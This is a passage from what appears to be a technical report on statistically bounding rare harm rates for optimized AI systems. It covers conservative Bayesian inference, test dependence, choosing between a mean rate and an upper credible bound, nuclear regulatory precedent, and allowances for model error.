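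*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism of the usual practice of choosing a prior because it is plausible or mathematically convenient. A full distribution contains far more detail than anyone actually knows. If the tests produced many failures, the data would outweigh the invented detail, but with no failures that detail can determine the result.

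### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by requiring only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in a million." Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method reports the least favorable conclusion that any of them gives after the tests. Bishop and colleagues developed the approach for safety-critical software after noting that experts find it hard to supply even one or two points of a prior distribution.

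In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that p is at most ε, and then sees n clean draws. The claim to be supported is that p is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The least favorable prior follows from two choices:

1. The probability θ must go somewhere between zero and ε. The least favorable place is exactly at ε, because the higher the rate, the less a clean record counts in its favor.
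2. The remaining 1 − θ must go somewhere above ε. The least favorable place is just above b. There the claim is false, but only barely, so the tests have the least chance of exposing it.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that any of these priors allows:

confidence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

It is easier to see what the tests contribute if we write this as odds:

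odds that p ≤ b ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × exp(n × (b − ε))

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in a million, sees 300,000 clean draws, and wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The prior odds are 9 to 1. The tests multiply them by exp(300,000 × 0.000009) = exp(2.7), or about 15, which gives odds of 134 to 1, or about 99.3% confidence. This is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the assessor's belief would give. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence in the same claim from the same draws.

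If b is below ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero however many clean draws there are, because all the probability θ might sit exactly at ε. An assessor who wants to claim a harm rate of 1 in 10 million therefore needs some prior grounds for a figure at least that low.

### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, which pose a similar problem because fatal accidents are rare. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. The 3/n rule gives the same figure.

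Zhao and colleagues then supposed that the developers were aiming for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the developers have succeeded needs 69 million failure-free miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require more or less testing than the standard rule, depending on the strength of the prior belief.

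Much therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. If an assessor claims 90% when the evidence supports only 10%, 69 million clean miles justify about 19% confidence instead of 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high figure could come from separate safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which are simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Experience with similarly verified systems could show how often such confidence was right. It is less clear where an operator would find comparable grounds for confidence in a reference distribution of human actions or language-model outputs. Researchers found large errors in their estimates of rare outputs from small language models, which suggests that 90% would often be too high.

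Developers also change their systems during testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that developers update after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more miles are needed. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is far more than the original car needed, because the original assessment started from a strong direct belief about the car's safety, while the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

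The same applies to a reference distribution. If the distribution is the output of a deployed model and the developer retrains that model, a small doubt about whether the new version is as safe can remove most of the old test record's value as evidence.

### How caution about one figure can be optimism about another

The least favorable prior depends on the question. The prior in the example above puts the doubtful 10% just above the claimed bound of 1 in 100,000. This is the worst case when estimating the probability that the rate is below the bound, but it is a mild assumption when estimating the mean rate, because it assumes that a rate above the bound is only slightly above it.

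Suppose the assessor has seen no failures in 1,000 draws and wants the mean harm rate. Reusing the same prior gives 1.9 in a million. But the stated belief allows the doubtful 10% to sit anywhere above 1 in a million, including near 1 in 1,000, where 1,000 draws without a failure would not be surprising. Placing it there gives a mean of 40 in a million, about 20 times higher. Zhao and colleagues show that the reverse is also a mistake, because using the worst prior for the mean to calculate confidence in a bound gives too much confidence. An operator therefore has to decide which figure will go into the safety bound before looking for the worst case.

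In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the least favorable prior for a different question, the chance that software will get through its next m uses without failing. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into several ranges and gives a probability for each. As the ranges narrow, the answer approaches the one from a full prior.

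Salako and Muhammad show how many more tests an assessor can need when the prior is only partly specified. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests to reach about 99% probability that the next 46 uses will all succeed. They then kept only the total probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 tests. Nine-tenths of those tests compensate for dropping the uniform prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within each range.

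They also warn against discarding all earlier results and starting again from zero after a test fails and engineers fix the fault, even though this sounds strict. According to earlier work they cite, it is more conservative to keep the old record, count the failure, and assume that the fix achieved nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure raises the total requirement in their example from 4,602 tests to 9,229.

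### Tests that resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent draws, but tests of language models or trading plans may not be independent. If a thousand test tasks are small variations on one another, a system that handles the first safely will probably handle the rest safely too, so the thousand tests may provide little more evidence than one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor cannot rule out dependence between tests. In its model, the outcome of each test may depend on the previous one. With the strongest positive dependence, every test has the same outcome as the first. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses then has an almost 0.9999 chance of passing all the tests, whether there are ten or ten billion.

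They found that if the assessor gives any probability to positive dependence, the conservative confidence rises to a peak and then falls toward zero as clean tests accumulate. When assessors had a 5% suspicion of positive dependence, this confidence stayed close to the ordinary result early on and then diverged from it. The divergence came later for assessors who started out more confident in the software. Suspicion of negative dependence, where failures tend to be spread out, made no noticeable difference.

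A small change to the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose one percentage point of the 10% doubt covers the possibility that the harm rate is just above 1 in 100,000 and the draws are so alike that they amount to a single test. After 300,000 clean draws the confidence is 97.9%, a little below the earlier 99.3%. It falls to 82% after 3 million and below 1% after 10 million. The prior puts all the favorable probability at a rate of 1 in a million, where 10 million independent draws would almost certainly have included a harm. The only explanation left for the clean record is that the draws amounted to a single test.

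Few people would lose confidence this way, because they would also consider that the harm rate might be much lower than 1 in a million. Salako and Zhao report that allowing some chance that the software has no faults seems to bring the results much closer together, but they call this preliminary. Their model also leaves out dependence that changes over time. After a very long run of tests without failures, an operator should still check whether the tests are too easy or the harm detector is broken, as well as whether the reference distribution is safe.

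### Varying conditions

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects to *black-box* assessments, which count miles and accidents but ignore where the miles were driven. A car could build up a long accident-free record on quiet motorways and then go into service in city traffic.

His alternative splits driving into several conditions, each with its own accident rate and share of future miles, and updates the rates and shares using the test record. In an invented example, cars drive 500 miles without an accident, yet the expected rate over all driving rises from 2.3 to about 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles. The assessor had expected 10% of driving to be in the most dangerous of five conditions, but about a quarter of the test miles were, so the model raises that condition's expected share of future driving to 23%. The accident-free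 miles lower the expected accident rate within each condition, but not by enough to offset the larger share of dangerous driving.

This result depends on using the test miles to estimate the future mix of driving. If the testers had deliberately chosen difficult roads and the original forecast of the mix still held, the same record would lower the expected rate to 2.0. Popov also assumes that miles without failures in one condition provide no information about the other conditions, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

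He argues that conservative Bayesian inference has the same weakness and can give more optimistic results than his own model. For the claim that the accident rate is at most 2 in 1,000, he reports a confidence of 41% before the tests, and afterwards 54% from the conservative method and 36% from his model. The 54% seems to come from misapplying the method. Placing the whole 41% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 reproduces it, but his prior gives rates that low a probability of only 3%. Placing it at 2 in 1,000, as the method requires, leaves the confidence at 41%. That is still above 36%, so his objection holds, but the gap is much smaller than he reports. No black-box method can give lower confidence after tests with no failures unless it also allows for doubt about the tests.

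An operator of an AI system faces the same risk when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose that only 1% of tasks can lead to the harm. A million clean draws then include about 10,000 of those tasks, so the bound on their harm rate is 3 in 10,000. As long as they remain 1% of the work, the overall bound is still 3 in a million. If they grow to half of the work, it rises to 150 in a million, which is 50 times higher, even though the system hasn't changed. Recording the type of each task and keeping a separate harm rate for the risky ones would let the operator see this increase.

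### Why test the reference distribution and not the optimized system

Testing the optimized system directly would take far fewer draws. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the operator would need 3,000 clean tasks for 95% confidence. To reach the same conclusion through the reference distribution with a ratio cap of 10,000, the operator would have to show that the harm rate under that distribution is below 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million clean draws. Each tenfold increase in the number of clean draws allows at most 3.3 more bits of selection.

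Live tests can cause the harm they are meant to rule out. If the optimized system causes a harm in 1 task out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance that 3,000 live tasks will include at least one. The 3/n rule rests on the same calculation, so any live test large enough to rule out a given harm rate will probably produce the harm if the system has that rate. Live testing is therefore an acceptable way to find out whether a system causes a minor fault, but not whether it causes a market crash.

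A common compromise is to start with limited use and expand as the clean record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this can justify. If an assessor is 90% sure at the start that a vehicle's design contains no dangerous fault, then a clean period of any length gives at least 94% confidence in a further period five times as long. They describe operating the system as a gamble, though, and a single mishap would destroy that confidence. A manufacturer can recover from an early accident in a small fleet, but nobody can use this method to learn about a harm that must not happen even once.

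At a harm rate of 1 in 10 million, running 30 million new live tasks from the reference distribution would cause three harms on average, the same number as 3,000 tasks at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But the operator often doesn't need new live tasks. People, or a model already in use, have carried out many of these actions in the ordinary course of work, and the operator can search the records for harms without adding to the risk. An optimized system has no such records until somebody runs it.

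The operator could also have experts examine plans without executing them. This is more reliable for plans from the reference distribution than for optimized plans, because strong selection can favor plans that look good to the people or programs judging them. A record from the reference distribution is reusable, because the bound of c times p holds for any score and any ratio cap. Conformal calibration, which calibrates the limit directly, can use the same kind of data. A clean record for an optimized system applies only to the score and the amount of selection used in the tests.

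The bound holds only if the records come from the same distribution that the ratio cap refers to. If the operator measures the cap against a model that imitates all traders, but the clean record comes from experienced professionals at one bank, the model's harm rate could be much higher than the rate inferred from the record.

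## Choosing between the mean rate and an upper credible bound

After testing, the operator still has a distribution of possible harm rates, but the formula c = t/p takes a single rate. The two serious candidates are the mean rate and an upper credible bound. The median is unsuitable because the true rate may be far above it. The *mean rate* is the harm rate averaged over the operator's uncertainty. An *upper credible bound* is a value chosen so that the operator assigns a stated probability, such as 95%, to the true rate being at or below it. The 95% bound is the 95th percentile of the distribution.

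In the running case, before any tests, the figures are far apart:

| Figure | Harms per million draws | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean rate | 1.4 | 14 |
| 95% bound | 4.4 | 44 |
| 99% bound | 21 | 212 |

The 99% bound is 15 times the mean. A million clean test draws would lower the mean only by a factor of nine, so choosing between the mean and the bound can matter more than a large testing program.

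### Two meanings of a tolerance

A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per task can mean that the overall probability of harm must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. This probability includes both the luck of the draw and the operator's doubt about the harm rate. For any particular harm rate p, the probability of harm is at most c times p. The overall probability is an average over all the rates that the operator considers possible, and c is the same for every one of them:

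overall probability of harm ≤ average of (c × p) = c × mean rate

The mean rate is therefore the right input for this kind of tolerance, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the running case, an operator who used the median could set a cap as high as 10,000, and 10,000 times the mean rate is 1.4%, or 14 times the tolerance.

The tolerance can instead mean that the operator must be, say, 95% confident that the system causes harm in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. This claim is about the one true harm rate and holds if c times p is at most t, so the operator should put the 95% bound into the formula. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue for claims of this kind. They describe a dependability case, a structured argument that a system is reliable enough, as reasoning that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence, and they want assessors to quantify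 that confidence.

In the running case, an operator who sets the cap by the mean accepts about a one-in-eight chance that c times p exceeds the tolerance, a 5% chance that it exceeds 3.1 in 1,000, and a 1% chance that it exceeds 15 in 1,000. The average stays within the tolerance because c times p is much more likely to be below it. If the operator sets the cap by the 95% bound instead, the overall probability of harm is at most 0.32 in 1,000, about a third of the tolerance.

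Whether to use the mean rate or an upper credible bound depends partly on who bears the risk. An insurer that covers thousands of unrelated systems can rely on the mean, because systems with unexpectedly high harm rates will be offset by others with low ones. The operator of a single system has more reason to use the upper bound, because if that system's harm rate turns out to be high, nothing offsets it, and the harm may recur until somebody notices.

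### The probability left above the bound

A 95% bound leaves a 5% chance that the true harm rate is higher, and it gives no information about how much higher. That 5% is fifty times the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. If harm were certain whenever the rate exceeded the bound, the overall probability of harm could be as high as:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051

An operator can therefore be 95% sure of meeting the tolerance while the overall probability of harm is about 5%. The operator cannot establish the overall probability from the bound alone. Bishop and colleagues point out that assessors can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so there is nearly always some probability that the claim is false.

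Raising the confidence level solves the problem but makes the limit much stricter. To certify an overall probability of 1 in 1,000 this way, the operator must be more than 99.9% confident in the bound. One option is to split the tolerance in half and require 99.95% confidence that c times p is at most 0.5 in 1,000. The remaining 0.05% then accounts for the other 0.5 in 1,000, even if harm is certain in those cases. In the running case, the 99.95% bound is 195 in a million, nearly 140 times the mean rate. This figure also depends on the far tail of a lognormal curve, where there is hardly any evidence to support it.

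The mean rate avoids the gap because it includes the rates above the 95% bound, each weighted by its probability. In the running case, most of the expected harm comes from these rates. The top 5% of the distribution contributes 74% of the mean, and the top 1% contributes nearly half. The bound is still higher than the mean at this spread, but not at every spread.

### When the mean is higher than the 95% bound

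For a lognormal with log spread s, the mean is 10^(1.151 × s²) times the median, and the 95% bound is 10^(1.645 × s) times the median. The two are equal at s = 1.645/1.151 = 1.43. Above that spread the mean is larger, so using the 95% bound is less cautious than using the mean. The crossover is at s = 1.11 for a 90% bound and s = 2.02 for a 99% bound.

The next table keeps the median at 1 in 10 million and caps rates at one. All rates are in harms per million draws.

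| Log spread s | Mean rate | 95% bound | 99% bound | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (error factor 3) | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 0.61 (error factor 10) | 0.27 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 21 | 74% |
| 1.43 | 22 | 22 | 210 | 95% |
| 2 | 770 | 195 | 4,500 | 99% |

At a log spread of 2, the mean is four times the 95% bound. An operator who set the cap by that bound would be 95% sure of meeting the tolerance, yet the overall probability of harm could be more than twice the tolerance. (The order reverses again at spreads above about 3.3, because rates can't exceed one. By then both figures are above 2%, and even plain imitation of the reference distribution would break the tolerance.)

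The 95% bound also adds less caution than you might expect. For a lognormal, it is at most 3.9 times the mean, a maximum reached at a spread of 0.71. The 99% bound is at most 15 times the mean, and the running case is almost exactly at that maximum.

A spread of 1.43 is plausible. An expert who allows for a factor of ten either way, and who is as overconfident as Britton and colleagues expect, should have stated a spread of about 1.5. The mean exceeds the 95% bound above 1.43 only for the lognormal before testing, and tests with no failures soon reverse the order. At a log spread of 2, after 10,000 draws without a failure, the mean is 3.8 in a million and the 95% bound is 19 in a million. The order matters most for operators who rely on expert judgment and have little or no test data.

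### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Another weakness of a percentile is that it depends on how the operator sorts the uncertainties. Risk analysts distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty, which is random variation in the world, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Random variation is part of the harm rate, while lack of knowledge determines the spread around it. The line between them is often unclear. In the trading example, an analyst could treat the thinness of the market as something that varies from day to day, or as an unknown fact about the market where the system will operate.

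Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, examined whether a risk analysis's findings depend on how analysts classify uncertainty. They simulated the pressure at which a corroding weld in a nuclear plant would rupture, using an outer loop for what the analyst does not know and an inner loop for random variation. They then moved inputs from one loop to the other and compared several ways of summarizing the output. One summary pooled all the simulated pressures, which suits a decision maker who doesn't care which kind of uncertainty produced them. Others kept the two kinds separate and reported a distribution of means or of percentiles. Unwin and colleagues concluded that if analysts keep the two kinds separate, their findings are generally unlikely to hold when inputs are reclassified.

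The running case shows the same problem. Suppose market conditions account for half the variance in the logarithm of the harm rate. If the operator reclassifies them as random daily variation, the mean rate stays at 1.4 in a million, but the 95% bound rises from 4.4 to 5.5 in a million. If the operator reclassifies all the uncertainty this way, no uncertainty about the rate remains, and the bound falls to the mean of 1.4 in a million. Neither change affects the overall probability of harm on one task.

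This favors the mean when people disagree about which uncertainties come from lack of knowledge and which from random variation. The distinction still matters, because further research can reduce only the first kind. An operator who reports a percentile should say which uncertainties it covers.

### What regulators use

Nuclear regulators have the longest record of comparing uncertain accident rates with numerical limits, and those in the United States use the mean. The NRC's *RG 1.174*, a guide for plant owners who want to change the terms of their license, deals mainly with the frequency of reactor core damage. The NRC will consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million per reactor-year without a calculation of the total frequency. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider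 a larger increase. Owners compare the mean of the calculated distribution with these limits.

In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain why the mean is used in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). It is simple to use, is consistent with classical decision theory, and reflects the uncertainty to some degree because it depends on the whole distribution. A more practical reason they give is that the NRC intended its safety goals to be compared with means. They add that the mean, like any single figure, leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

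A limit has to be compared with the kind of estimate it was set for, whether that is a mean or an upper bound. If the NRC kept its limits but began comparing 95% bounds with them, it would tighten its rules without having decided to. An AI operator can unintentionally loosen a standard by borrowing a tolerance from an industry that uses upper bounds and comparing it with a mean.

The mean is also only one part of the NRC's method. It covers uncertainty about the inputs, such as failure rates, and any alternative models that the analysts have given explicit probabilities. The NRC considers other doubts about the model, and about hazards the analysis omits, unsuited to such a formal calculation. Plant owners must therefore identify the assumptions that could change the decision, try reasonable alternatives, and show that the result generally stays within the guidelines. The NRC deliberately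 keeps the limits imprecise, and it reviews results more intensively the closer they are to a limit. The plant must also keep its physical safety margins and several independent layers of protection. An AI operator who adopts the mean without these other checks is less careful than the NRC.

The nuclear precedent also comes from a field with much narrower spreads, where worked examples typically have error factors of 3 to 10. As the table shows, at those spreads most of the mean comes from the bottom 95% of the distribution, about which analysts have some evidence, whereas in the running case most of it comes from the top 5%.

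The mean and the 95th percentile also differ in how many random samples an analyst needs to estimate them to the same relative precision. For a lognormal with an error factor of 10, Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, calculated about 170,000 samples for the mean and about 237,000 for the 95th percentile, and concluded that percentiles need more. But his formulas give the opposite result once the log spread exceeds about 0.7. At a spread of 1, the mean needs about 5.4 million samples and the 95th percentile about 640,000. An operator can avoid sampling by using the exact formula for a lognormal, but not when the distribution comes out of a simulation.

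AI regulation is much less specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk and take into account three sources of uncertainty: the risk itself, since a model may become more capable after the assessment; the assessment, including how accurate similar ones have been; and the chance that safeguards will fail or that people will get around them.

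The chapter gives no number for the margin and does not mention a mean or a percentile. It could hardly do so, because it also lets developers describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical." An operator could argue that any of the upper three figures for the running case includes an appropriate margin, although the highest of the three is 15 times the lowest. But the code does require developers to describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office and to list foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a harm rate, a useful report would give the tolerance, the figure compared with it, and the distribution that figure came from.

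Past accuracy is the most helpful guide for setting the spread. If earlier estimates of rare events were typically wrong by an order of magnitude, an operator who claims a spread of 0.3 should have to explain why the new estimate is more accurate.

### The case against upper bounds

Engineers have argued for decades about whether safety calculations should be deliberately pessimistic. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) illustrates the two approaches with a backup battery. In the traditional approach, engineers set a conservative limit and treat the battery as empty once it passes that limit, even though it probably has charge left. In the probabilistic approach, they estimate the chance that it is empty at each point. A decision maker will be more comfortable with a 5% chance than a 95% chance, but no sharp line separates safe from unsafe.

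One objection to pessimistic figures is that they accumulate. The bound of c times p already assumes that every harmful action scores well enough to survive selection. If the operator then uses the 95th percentile for each factor in the harm rate, and another percentile for the total, nobody can say how cautious the final answer is. Means avoid this problem when an operator adds up several kinds of harm. The NRC notes that adding the means for different hazards at a plant is mathematically correct. If an AI system could cause ten kinds of harm, each with the distribution in the running case, the mean number of harms is 14 per million draws. The sum of the ten 95% bounds is 44 per million, which is not, in general, the 95% bound on the total.

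Pessimism can also distort comparisons. Analysts of nuclear plants often study the main hazards in detail and use cruder, more conservative methods for the minor ones. The NRC warns that this can mislead people about how much each hazard contributes. An operator choosing between two reference distributions can make a similar mistake. Suppose one has a well-studied harm rate, with a median of 4 in a million and a log spread of 0.3, and the other is the distribution in the running case. The well-studied one would cause 3.6 times as much harm on average, because its mean rate is 5.1 in a million and the other's is 1.4. But its 99% bound is 20 in a million and the other's is 21, so it looks slightly safer to an operator who compares only the bounds.

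Using the upper bound will also lead operators to refuse or weaken useful systems. In the running case, using the 99% bound instead of the mean cuts the cap by a factor of 15. That may be a serious loss if the system does medical research, and going without a useful system may itself harm people. The EU chapter calls for effort in proportion to the risk and encourages safeguards that preserve beneficial capabilities, but it also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment of the risk.

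### The case for upper bounds

Defenders of upper bounds correctly point out that underestimating the harm rate is much worse than overestimating it. A severe harm is a reason to set a low tolerance, but it does not follow that the operator should also replace the mean rate with an upper bound. Suppose that every tenfold increase in selection brings the same benefit, and that the expected loss is the severity of the harm times its probability. The best cap on selection is then inversely proportional to the product of the severity and the mean rate, so a more severe harm lowers the cap, but the calculation still uses the mean rather than a percentile.

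Each additional order of magnitude in the rate of harm multiplies expected harm by ten, and the mean reflects this growth, unlike a percentile. A percentile would be the best choice if the penalty for an error grew in proportion to its size in orders of magnitude. For example, if underestimating by one order were 19 times as bad as overestimating by one order, the best estimate would be the 95th percentile, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95.

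The argument from unequal losses is stronger when the operator or the public could not recover from a bad outcome. An operator who will deploy only one system and can't withdraw it quickly may reasonably refuse a one-in-eight chance that its true harm probability is above the limit, even if the average is acceptable. Such an operator can limit the 95% bound as well as the overall probability.

Defenders of the upper bound can also argue that nobody knows the tail well enough to trust the mean. This matters little at an error factor of 3 but is serious in the running case, where nearly half the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution. If the operator raises the log spread from 1 to 1.2, the mean more than triples while the 95% bound only doubles, and few experts could justify choosing one spread over the other. Adding a 1% chance that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 raises the mean eightfold,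 from 1.4 to 11 in a million, but raises the 95% bound only from 4.4 to 5.6 in a million.

The upper bound is steadier than the mean in these examples because it largely ignores the tail, so it doesn't protect against the highest harm rates if the tail is real. A 1% chance of a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would add more to the expected harm than all the other possibilities combined. A rough estimate of the mean that includes this chance is better than leaving it out. The limit should also include a separate allowance for the chance that the whole model is wrong.

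The most defensible rule is to calculate both the mean rate and the 95% upper bound and put the larger one into the formula. The system then meets the tolerance both as an overall probability and with 95% confidence, provided that the distribution is right. For a lognormal, adding the 95% confidence requirement lowers the cap by at most a factor of 3.9, or about two bits of selection. In the running case, the larger figure is the 95% bound of 4.4 in a million. An operator with a log spread of 2 and no test data would have to use the mean, because it would be larger than the bound.

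## Allowing for the chance that the estimating model is wrong

The mean rate and the upper credible bound come from the same distribution, which is built from assumptions, data and arithmetic. If any of these contains a serious mistake, the true harm rate may lie far outside the distribution. A mean rate of 1.4 in a million is therefore conditional on the model being sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that for very small probabilities, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated figure.

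Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors can't include the possibility that their own argument fails, so a reader has to add it:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Together these add a one in a million risk, which makes the total a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been unsound. Even if the report's figure were zero, the one in a million risk from an unsound argument would remain.

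A flaw could also mean that the true probability is lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but an estimate of one in a billion is already so close to zero that almost any probability would be higher if the model is flawed. Allowing for the chance of a flaw would make no practical difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis using this argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

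That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that we would see a surviving Earth even if such disasters were common, because nobody is left to observe destroyed planets. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, although the correction relied on a further model of how planets form.

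The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it would create black holes that could consume the Earth. A 2008 safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. Second, if they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

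Ord and colleagues then asked what a person would have to believe to accept the remaining risk. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if the acceptable limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming this without a substantive argument would be too bold, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

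Physicists could reasonably answer that 0.15% is not very low, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a way for the Earth to be destroyed. But that answer is the kind of argument Ord and colleagues asked for, because it addresses the case where the safety argument is unsound.

### A floor under the harm rate

In the running case, suppose there is a 1% chance that the model behind the lognormal distribution is wrong, and that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 if it is. In harms per million draws, the total is:

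0.99 × 1.4 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.4

The second term, 10 in a million, is the *model-error allowance*. It is seven times the mean rate from the lognormal, and better estimates inside the model do nothing to reduce it:

| Estimate inside the model | Mean rate if the model is sound (per million) | Total (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Median 1 in 10 million, log spread 1 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Median 1 in 10 million, log spread 0.3 | 0.13 | 10.1 |
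| Median 1 in 10 billion, log spread 1 | 0.0014 | 10.0 |
| Harm impossible | 0 | 10.0 |

An operator who narrowed the log spread from 1 to 0.3 would cut the mean rate elevenfold but the total by only 11%.

An upper credible bound calculated inside the model does not account for the chance that the model is wrong. It is 4.4 in a million whether that chance is 1% or 20%. If the operator set the ratio cap by that bound, the cap would be about 226, and the overall probability of harm would be up to 2.6 in 1,000, well above the tolerance. The operator can still use the larger of the mean and the 95% bound if both are calculated from the combined distribution. A 1% chance of modeling error barely changes the 95% bound, so the mean, 11.4 in a million, is now the larger figure and the one to use.

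Engineers sometimes allow for such doubts by weakening a claim by a fixed factor. Bloomfield and colleagues mention the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where assessors weakened the reliability claim by a factor of ten because of doubts about how the software had been developed. But the smaller the estimate, the smaller the margin a fixed factor adds. A factor of ten raises a rate of one in a billion only to one in 100 million, which would be far too low if the main risk is that the whole estimate is mistaken.

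Evidence from outside the model can lower the floor. If the true harm rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance that 3,000 draws would all be harmless. Observing such a run therefore cuts the probability that the rate is that high from 1% to about 0.05%, and the allowance falls from 10 to 0.5 in a million.

This works only for mistakes that the tests would expose. A clean record gives no reassurance if the harm detector is broken, or if the tests leave out conditions that the system will meet in use, which was Popov's complaint about black-box assessments. Suppose a fifth of the 1% is doubt of this kind. After a million clean draws, the mean rate inside the model is down to 0.16 in a million, but the hidden mistakes still add 2.7 in a million, about 17 times as much. (Their probability rises from 0.2% to 0.27%, because a broken test explains a clean record slightly better than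 a working one does.)

Mistakes in the safety bound need a separate allowance. The ratio cap multiplies any error in the harm rate, so a lower cap reduces that error's effect. But a lower cap doesn't help if the software fails to enforce it at all. Suppose this failure has a 1% chance of happening, and the system would then cause harm in one task out of ten. That adds 1 in 1,000 to the probability of harm per task, which is the entire tolerance.

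### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for base rates of error in published science and in work where mistakes can kill people. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Most retractions followed honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these figures are closer to a lower limit on the error rate. Hospitals made dosing errors in roughly 1% to 2% of drug administrations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

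These figures come from different kinds of work and measure different kinds of error. Many of the errors were probably too small to change a conclusion. A harm estimate fails for this purpose only if it is wrong by orders of magnitude. Ord and colleagues settled on about 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. At that rate, a 30-step argument has about a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

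They also divided the possible mistakes into three kinds:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

In the trading example, the theory might be wrong about how traders react to a large sale, the model might leave out another way for a crash to start, or someone might confuse natural logarithms with base-10 ones in the calculation. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, experts who knew the stakes predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction in lithium-7 that produced most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory didn't include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about.

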